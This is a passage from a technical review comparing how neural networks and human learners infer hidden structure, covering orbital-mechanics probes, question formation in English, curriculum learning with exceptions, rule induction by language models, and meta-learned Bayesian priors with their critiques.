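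More extensive fine-tuning gave more favourable results. When the models had to report which colour had more discs on the board, the transformer trained on Othello was right 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for one that started from random weights. Training on the game had evidently taught it something useful about the board. The researchers argue that adaptation is the right thing to test, because people mostly use large pretrained models for new tasks. Models that scored better on the probe tended to do better on such tasks, with correlations between 0.46 and 0.97, but the comparison included only a handful of models.

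Another objection is that a model may not need the proposed state for its training task. In the main orbital data, each planet is much lighter than its sun, and the simulation ignores the pull of planets on each other. A planet's mass then has almost no effect on its path, yet the gravitational force on it is proportional to that mass. A model that predicts the path perfectly therefore does not need to represent the mass. The mass is also barely identifiable, in the sense used earlier, because a model could hardly infer it from positions.

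The researchers partly addressed this objection. In the experiment on the strength of the force, the fine-tuning data included two true values from every test system, so only the distance varied within a system. They also trained a model on pairs of bodies with more similar masses and gave it some labels from every sequence. The model still extrapolated poorly, and symbolic regression gave F ∝ m₁/exp(r). The objection therefore weakens the claim about masses but doesn't explain the whole failure.

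Results from a transformer trained only on orbits may also reveal little about large general models, whose training data includes physics textbooks. The researchers gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro a planet's positions at 450 times and the strength of the force at ten of them, without telling the models that these numbers were forces. Most of the predictions for the other times were poor. But this test covered only five solar systems, did not use the full probe, and used 2025 models that newer ones have since surpassed.

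### Getting a network to represent force

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced part of the orbital failure to design choices and tried to correct them. The original model divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin its own randomly initialised vector, so neighbouring bins were at first as unrelated as distant ones. Even after the model had trained on 20 billion tokens, a linear probe could recover the coordinates from these vectors with an R² of only about 0.86, and a circular orbit became four blurred clusters. With such an inaccurate representation of position, a model can't calculate distances well, or forces that depend on them.

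In experiments with simple waves, D training tokens and V bins led to a map whose error followed

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D⁻¹·¹⁵ × V¹·³³.

By this formula, keeping the map equally accurate with twice as many bins takes about 2.2 times as much data. An engineer can use fewer bins or give the network continuous coordinates, which need no learned map.

The original researchers had found that continuous coordinates worked less well than bins. Liu and colleagues attribute this to small errors that accumulate when a network predicts from its own earlier predictions. In their tests, simulated planets fell into the sun or flew away. Adding random noise to the input positions during training taught the network to correct such errors. With a suitable amount of noise, continuous coordinates gave better predictions than bins at every size of training set.

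These changes were not enough to make the network represent force precisely. For that, Liu and colleagues limited how many past positions the network could see. Newton's law gives a planet's acceleration a(t) from its current position, and for a short time step Δt the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt².

Two positions are therefore enough if the network can work out the acceleration. With a long history, a network can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along it, following Johannes Kepler's earlier description of orbits. The table shows how well linear probes could read the variables for each method, measured by R².

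| Past positions visible | Force | Shape and orientation of the ellipse |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

Both networks represent something that isn't in the data, so a model can lack a precise force variable without relying on surface cues. The ellipse was also the better hidden structure for the training task, because noise affects an ellipse fitted to many points less than it affects a force calculated from two points. The network with the longer history therefore made more accurate predictions.

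Liu and colleagues call the limit on history a minimal inductive bias, but it works only because their setting is simpler than the original, with one planet, one time step and a sun with the same mass in every orbit. If the sun's mass varied, as it did in the original data, two positions would not determine the acceleration, and the network would need at least one more to infer the mass. An engineer therefore has to know a lot about the hidden law before choosing the limit.

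The evidence also comes only from linear probes, without interventions. Liu and colleagues suspect that a network representing force would generalise better to unfamiliar situations. Running the inductive bias probe on their two networks would test this directly. A network that extrapolates from force should recover Newton's law from a few labelled examples, while one that extrapolates from ellipses might not.

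## How human learners and neural networks infer hidden structure

Researchers can give people and neural networks the same examples and extrapolation tests, then compare their answers to see whether they generalise in the same way. A fair comparison is difficult, though, because people bring years of other experience to the task, and experimenters usually have to infer what people represent from their answers and reaction times.

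### Forming questions in English

English speakers turn "The dog can swim" into "Can the dog swim?" A learner could do this by moving either the first auxiliary verb (such as "can" or "is") or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. The results differ only when another auxiliary comes before the main clause's.

| Statement | Word-order rule | Structural rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The dog can swim. | Can the dog swim? | Can the dog swim? |
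| The dog that is barking can swim. | Is the dog that barking can swim? | Can the dog that is barking swim? |

English speakers follow the structural rule, although most of the sentences they hear fit both rules. The word sequence doesn't mark where the subject ends, so to learn the structural rule, a learner has to infer how the words group into phrases.

Early results for networks showed the opposite preference. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues trained recurrent networks to turn statements into questions, and the networks learned a rule based on word order. In 2023, Yedetore and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers on more realistic data, about 8.5 million words of English that parents had spoken to their children. These models predicted ordinary sentences well, but the questions they formed were more consistent with the word-order rule than with a rule based on sentence structure.

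Later work showed that the rule a network learns depends on how it is trained. In 2023, Murty and colleagues kept training transformers long after their accuracy on familiar kinds of sentences had stopped improving, and the networks eventually learned the structural rule. In 2024, Qin and colleagues found that training on sentences with a clause embedded in the middle made networks more likely to learn the structural rule. With some mixtures of sentences, the rule learned depended on the network's random starting weights.

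In *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!*, Futrell and Mahowald (2026) emphasise a 2025 study in which Ahuja and colleagues reused the 2018 training data with a more realistic training objective. This time, the models learned the structural rule. Futrell and Mahowald compare this to Bayesian learning from indirect evidence. A grammar with phrases may explain the whole set of sentences better than one without them, even if no sentence directly shows how to form the disputed question.

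These results rule out the idea that networks can only learn rules about word order. They don't show that a network would find the structural rule from a child's experience, because Murty and colleagues' networks went over the same artificial sentences far more often than any child would. But the networks trained on parents' speech received only transcripts, without intonation or any view of what the parents were talking about, so their failure doesn't show that children need a built-in preference for structure.

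The experiments on question formation mostly concern behaviour. For evidence about internal representations, Futrell and Mahowald cite probes and interventions that found hierarchical structure in language models, some of it common to several languages. They acknowledge that these models can still analyse a sentence wrongly and don't always generalise as people seem to.

### A simple rule and its exceptions

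In *Curriculum unlearning in humans and neural networks* (2026), Rubruck, Zhang and colleagues matched people and networks much more closely by training a separate network on each participant's exact sequence of examples. The 207 participants learned to sort eight cartoon bugs into good and bad. The bugs differed in their wings, body pattern and antennae, with two versions of each. One feature, such as the wings, gave the right answer for six bugs and the wrong one for the other two. All the features were visible, and only the rule connecting them to the labels was hidden.

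Each participant had 240 trials with feedback, in five blocks of 48, and then a test without feedback. The matching network had 32 hidden neurons and received each bug as three numbers, one per feature, each −1 or 1.

People and networks both tended to learn the rule before the exceptions. Participants who saw all the bugs mixed together throughout were correct on only 44% of the exceptions in the first block, which is worse than guessing, as expected if they applied the rule to every bug. By the third block, 30 of these 63 participants followed the rule alone and 16 followed the rule with its exceptions. The networks' accuracy on the exceptions also stayed below chance for more than half of training.

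Other participants saw examples in a planned order, called a curriculum. In one group, exceptions rose from none of the trials in the first block to half in the last. Another group had the reverse order. All groups saw each bug equally often overall. The table shows the share of learners whose test answers best matched each strategy.

| Exceptions during training | People, rule and exceptions | People, rule only | Networks, rule and exceptions | Networks, rule only |
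| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Added gradually | 65.3% | 22.2% | 51.4% | 19.4% |
| Mixed in throughout | 44.4% | 30.2% | 41.3% | 39.7% |
| Withdrawn gradually | 19.4% | 56.9% | 29.2% | 58.3% |

Some of this agreement comes from fitting. The researchers chose the networks' learning rate, internal noise and rate of random answers (30%) to match average human accuracy, including accuracy under each curriculum. However, adding exceptions gradually helped networks learn them in 34 of the 35 combinations of learning rate and noise they tried, so this benefit doesn't depend on the fit.

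The examples the networks saw last also affected their results. When every network was given one more block with the same mixture of bugs, the benefit of gradually adding exceptions shrank from 6.3 to 4.0 percentage points, and the harm from withdrawing them disappeared. People did not get this extra block, so some of the differences between the human groups may also reflect what they saw last.

### How earlier learning affects the exceptions

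To explain the curriculum's effect, Rubruck and colleagues measured how many directions the networks' hidden representations varied in. Their measure, the participation ratio, is

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where λᵢ is the variance along the i-th main direction. Two directions with equal variance give a ratio of 2, while variances of 25 and 1 give about 1.08.

As a network learns the one-feature rule, its hidden layer starts to vary mostly along one direction. The other features then produce little activation and therefore weak gradients, so the network is slow to learn that they matter. A growing share of exceptions helps the network represent those features again. At the end of training, the ratio averaged 2.37 with exceptions added gradually and 2.27 with exceptions mixed in throughout. This difference is small, but across all the networks, the ratio correlated with accuracy on the exceptions (r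 = 0.70).

If this account is right, the curriculum should help most when earlier learning has led a learner to attend to a single feature. The researchers tested this with another 1,027 participants, who first learned to sort a different set of bugs. One group learned a rule based on one feature, while the other learned a rule based on a combination of two, like the parity tasks described earlier. After this first task, the matching networks had a participation ratio of 1.09 for the one-feature rule and 2.93 for the two-feature rule.

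All participants then learned the rule with exceptions. Gradually adding exceptions raised the share of people who had learned both the rule and the exceptions by the last block from 41.7% to 78.8% after the one-feature task, and from 51.4% to 73.4% after the two-feature task. The networks also benefited more after the one-feature task, with accuracy on exceptions rising by 5.1 percentage points, compared with 1.8 after the two-feature task. When the researchers froze the hidden layer at its starting weights and trained only the output, gradually adding exceptions still helped, but the size of the benefit no longer depended on the first task.

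This is good evidence that compression causes the effect in the networks. The evidence for people is indirect, because the study did not measure brain activity. During the one-feature task, people came to respond more slowly when the relevant feature changed from one bug to the next than when the other features changed. Those who showed this pattern most strongly later benefited most from the curriculum. But people may still represent a feature that they ignore when deciding.

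The task also differed in form. People had to pick out the features from pictures, while the networks received them ready-made.

### Learning the meaning of a made-up adjective

*LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, by Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025), compares people with language models on a wider range of rules. It uses data from a 2016 experiment in which people learned the meaning of a made-up adjective such as "wudsy". They saw sets of one to five objects that varied in size, colour and shape, chose which ones they thought were wudsy, and were then told the correct answer.

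The experiment had 112 hidden rules. Thirty-four combined features of a single object, as in "blue or small, but not both", and the other 78 involved comparing it with other objects, as in "the only blue object in its set". About 22 people learned each rule from roughly 75 objects. The language models read descriptions such as "medium blue rectangle" and the correct labels for all earlier sets. The table shows accuracy on the last quarter of the objects for two of the best models, from 2023 and 2024.

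| Learner | Rules about one object | Rules that compare objects |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 93.2% | 79.2% |
| GPT-4 | 98.7% | 73.7% |
| Gemma-7B | 96.9% | 78.4% |

Learners can reach similar accuracy with different rules, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to state the rule it had inferred. They compared its answers with those of a Bayesian learner that builds rules from logical operators and prefers short ones. When the rule was "not a circle", GPT-4 answered "triangle or rectangle". When it was "one of the smallest in the set", GPT-4 listed combinations of size and shape that accounted for only 35% of the labels, while the Bayesian learner found a rule equivalent to the true one.

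By the last set, GPT-4 had produced a rule equivalent to the true one for 44.1% of the rules about one object and for none of the rules that compare objects. The Bayesian learner did so for 82.4% and 22.7%, respectively. GPT-4's rules matched its own labels for about 96% of objects, so they described its behaviour, but this doesn't show how the network computed the labels.

In another experiment, the researchers studied how answers changed as examples accumulated. They fine-tuned Gemma-7B to predict what share of people would call each object wudsy, then tested it on lists of objects it had not seen. Its predictions explained 84.8% of the variance in people's responses and matched them better than those of the Bayesian learner, whose settings also came from human data. When fine-tuned on the correct labels instead, Gemma was right 92.7% of the time late in a list but explained only 57.6%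 of the variance, so learning the rules well was not enough to match people this closely.

The fine-tuned model matched people about as well on 20 rules that the researchers had left out of the fine-tuning. Most of those rules shared parts with rules used in the fine-tuning. On two rules about majorities and minorities, which had no such overlap, the fine-tuning made hardly any difference.

Loo and colleagues suggest that people may lack a strong preference for short rules, and may instead add a new piece to their rule when an example doesn't fit. The support for this is weak because the long rules came from GPT-4, but the model that closely matched people was a fine-tuned Gemma, whose rules nobody elicited. The participants' descriptions of their own rules were also too vague to show which rules they were using.

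Testing learners on a new shape might show which rule they use. As long as every object is a circle, a triangle or a rectangle, "not a circle" and "triangle or rectangle" always give the same answer. If the next object were a star, only a learner using "not a circle" would call it wudsy.

### Regular shapes

People show a preference for geometric regularity that ordinary neural networks seem to lack. In a 2021 study, Sablé-Meyer and colleagues showed participants six quadrilaterals. Five had the same shape in different sizes and orientations, and the sixth had one corner out of place. The shapes ranged from squares to quadrilaterals with no parallel sides, equal sides or right angles. People of different ages, cultures and levels of education found the odd one out more easily when the shapes were more regular. Monkeys performed above chance, but regularity did not affect their performance.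 A convolutional network trained to recognise objects behaved like the monkeys.

Sablé-Meyer and colleagues concluded that people represent shapes with discrete symbols, such as a symbol for a right angle. In *Relational Constraints on Neural Networks Reproduce Human Biases Towards Abstract Geometric Regularity*, Campbell, Kumar and colleagues (2023) tested another possibility. They built networks with a relational bottleneck, which restricts part of a network to using relations between representations instead of the representations themselves.

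One of their tasks tested memory. The network saw a figure, then three blank images, and then six figures from which it had to choose the original. A convolutional network turned each picture into a vector, and an LSTM carried the first figure's vector m through the delay. In the ordinary version, the final layer received m and all six candidate vectors. In the constrained version, it received only the cosine similarity between m and each candidate c:

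(m · c) / (‖m‖ ‖c‖).

If m is (3, 4), for example, a candidate at (6, 8) has a similarity of 1 and one at (4, 3) has a similarity of 0.96. The final layer receives only these similarities, so it can't learn a separate response for each figure. A rule such as choosing the candidate with the highest similarity works just as well for figures that weren't in the training data.

Both versions reached nearly perfect accuracy on the training figures. The researchers then tested both on the trials that people had completed in an earlier study, which had new figures and wrong answers chosen to resemble the right one. The ordinary network did much worse than people, while the constrained one did nearly as well as they had. When the delay grew from 3 steps to 20, both got worse, but the constrained network stayed well ahead.

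With suitable training, a constrained network was also sensitive to regularity, as humans are, in the task with four-sided figures. However, one training objective for that task was based on distances between the shapes' geometric features, which may account for part of the sensitivity. In the memory task, a program that builds shapes from symbolic instructions generated the training figures. The network needed no symbols of its own, but its training data was very regular in structure, and Campbell and colleagues caution that the bottleneck may not be enough with poorer data.

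These behavioural comparisons show that a network without explicit symbols can match people in these tasks, but not that people have a relational bottleneck. They also do not establish how much of the human preference comes from prior experience, since adults have seen far more shapes than the network.

### Giving a network a Bayesian learner's preferences

Campbell and colleagues changed a network's architecture to give it a more human-like bias. In *Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks*, McCoy and Griffiths (2025) changed only the starting weights.

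They began with a Bayesian learner by Yang and Piantadosi that infers the rule behind a set of strings. It ranks each hypothesis h by

P(h) × P(D | h),

where D is the data and P(h) is the prior probability of the hypothesis. The prior favours languages that take few building blocks to define, such as "one or more copies of". With few examples, it has a large effect on which language the learner chooses.

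McCoy and Griffiths used this prior to generate artificial languages and trained an LSTM on them by meta-learning, which means learning from many tasks how to learn a new one. Each of 25,000 episodes worked as follows:

1. The program drew a language from the prior and generated separate training and test strings.
2. It copied the network and trained the copy on the training strings in the usual way.
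3. It measured the copy's error on the test strings.
4. It adjusted the original network's weights so that a new copy would have a lower test error after the same training.

A network with a single weight w illustrates how meta-learning adjusts the starting weight. Suppose the error on a task is (w − t)², where t is the best weight for that task, and one training step moves w halfway to t. If t is either 9 or 11, a network that starts at 0 reaches 4.5 or 5.5 after one step. A network that starts at 10 reaches 9.5 or 10.5, which is much closer to the target. Meta-learning would therefore move the starting weight towards 10.

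McCoy and Griffiths tested the network on 56 artificial languages, using 1 to 10,000 example strings from each. It needed about as many examples as the Bayesian learner, whereas an identical LSTM with random starting weights needed about ten times as many. It also took at most five minutes per language, compared with up to seven days for the Bayesian learner.

This speed made it practical to train the network on English. A 2023 preprint of McCoy and Griffiths's paper reports results for the same 8.5 million words of parents' speech that Yedetore and colleagues used. The table gives the networks' perplexity on new sentences. A perplexity of 20 means the next word is as hard to predict as a choice among 20 equally likely words.

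| Hidden units | Share of the corpus | Random starting weights | Meta-learned starting weights |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 64 | 1/32 | 57.4 | 51.2 |
| 1,024 | 1/2 | 23.4 | 22.7 |
| 1,024 | All | 19.75 | 19.67 |

The improvement was largest in the top row, at about 11%, and less than half a percent with the whole corpus. The effect on data needs was therefore large for artificial languages and much smaller for English, where the network also had to adapt from vocabularies of at most ten symbols to one of about 17,000 words.

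The meta-learned network's clearest benefits in English involved patterns like those in the artificial languages. It was generally better at judging sentences with repeated phrases, such as "The book on the chair in the room by the kitchen is blue." On one set of sentence pairs, its advantage disappeared when the researchers left out the items that tested this repetition.

### What the starting weights provide

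*Comment on "Modeling rapid language learning by distilling Bayesian priors into artificial neural networks"* (Tarshish et al., 2026) argues that meta-learning doesn't give the network a prior. Meta-learning changes the network's starting point, but when the network learns a new language, its objective is the usual prediction error.

Suppose a network with a single weight, w, starts at 10, and its few examples of a new task suggest a weight of 2. A learner that minimises (w − 2)² + (w − 10)², where the second term acts as a prior, settles at 6 however long it trains. Without the second term, the network is also at 6 after one step, but after five steps it is at 2.25 and the starting point has almost no influence. Stopping early can therefore imitate a prior, but only if training stops at the right time. Well and colleagues note that researchers have proved a close correspondence between the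 two only for linear regression under specific assumptions.

McCoy and Griffiths stopped training early, after 6 to 15 passes through the data in the settings that Well and colleagues examined. When Well and colleagues extended training to 55 passes, error on the training strings kept falling while error on new strings gradually rose. The increase was clearest for languages with many possible strings, where few of the test strings had appeared in training.

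Well and colleagues also looked for a counting rule in two of the languages. The original evaluation considered only the 25 most common strings of each language, but they checked whether the network predicted the end of the string at the right place for every length up to n = 1,000.

| Training strings | aⁿbⁿ, longest n in training | aⁿbⁿ, correct up to | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, longest n in training | aⁿbⁿcⁿ, correct up to |
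| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 4 | 51 | 8 | 21 |
| 1,000 | 16 | 38 | 20 | 38 |
| 100,000 | 37 | 45 | 30 | 82 |

In every case, the network handled strings longer than those it was trained on, so it had learned more than a list of training strings. But its count drifted. For aⁿbⁿ, even training on 100,000 strings didn't fix this, although an LSTM can represent an exact counter. With 1,000 training strings, the network still scored perfectly on the original evaluation, which included no strings long enough to reveal the drift.

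Well and colleagues ran these tests on one of the 40 networks that McCoy and Griffiths published, and expect similar results for the others, which differ only in their random seed.

*Meta-Learning Neural Mechanisms rather than Bayesian Priors* (Goodale, Mascarenhas and Lakretz, 2025) argues that the faster learning comes from useful mechanisms, such as counters, that the network acquires through meta-learning, rather than from a preference for simplicity. The language ab, abab, ababab is arguably simpler than ab, aabb, aaabbb, but only the second requires a counter. In the paper's experiments, meta-training on a single language could help as much as meta-training on 5,000, provided the language encouraged the network to learn a useful mechanism. If the starting weights mainly transmitted a prior over languages, one language should not be enough. An approximate counter would also fit the drift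 that Well and colleagues found.

Evidence from inside neural networks is still developing. *Linking Rapid Learning to Compositional Structure in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that the weights of meta-learned networks have a regular geometry, in which additive analogies hold between the weights for related functions. This pattern appeared across architectures and was much more robust after meta-learning than after ordinary pretraining.

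Even a successful transfer would not explain where people's preferences come from. McCoy and Griffiths use meta-learning to build a model with a chosen bias, and do not claim that children acquire their biases this way. *More accurate behavioral predictions with hybrid Bayesian-connectionist models* (2026) has the same limitation. Its method trains a network on artificial data from a Bayesian model, then fine-tunes it on human behaviour. This can improve predictions of what people do without describing how they came to do it.

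### Whether people need a stronger bias

Futrell and Mahowald argue that the soft biases of ordinary networks are enough for them to learn much of the structure of language. They reject the argument that a model trained on strings of words can represent only the statistics of those strings, because the same reasoning would imply that people who learn a language from sound can represent only patterns of sound. In *The New Associationism*, Rothschild (2026) similarly argues that the success of deep learning undermines an old claim about learning in general, that gradual learning from errors is too limited to explain human abilities. He adds that this success also depends on sophisticated architectures.

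The main weakness of this position is that current AI systems learn from vastly more data than any person encounters. Rothschild acknowledges this, and also that their algorithms have no known counterpart in the brain. A large model's command of grammar therefore shows that a learner with soft biases can acquire grammar, but not that a child with the same biases could. *Does distilling Bayesian priors into language models support rapid language learning?*, another comment on McCoy and Griffiths, makes this objection to earlier attempts with ordinary language models, and argues that the meta-learning simulations don't show rapid learning of English either. The small gain on the full corpus of parents' speech is consistent with that criticism.

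The opposing position is that people have a stronger bias towards compact rules than standard training gives networks. This can explain how someone might learn a general rule from a few examples, and the description-length experiments support the claim that prediction error alone doesn't reliably favour exact rules. But the evidence that people have this bias is less direct. Well and colleagues compared the network with an ideal Bayesian learner, not with human participants. Even a person who knew the rule might lose count after hearing 39 a's in a row, because of limited memory. The bug experiment does show that people start with simple rules, but small networks did too, without a penalty on description length.

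McCoy and Griffiths suggest comparing such proposals by giving otherwise identical networks different biases, training them all on the kind of data that children receive, and seeing which ones learn most like people. For English questions, researchers would check whether a network's errors match children's after similar exposure, including on sentences where the word-order rule and the structural rule give different answers. Given the results on early stopping, they would also have to check that each bias lasts through training.
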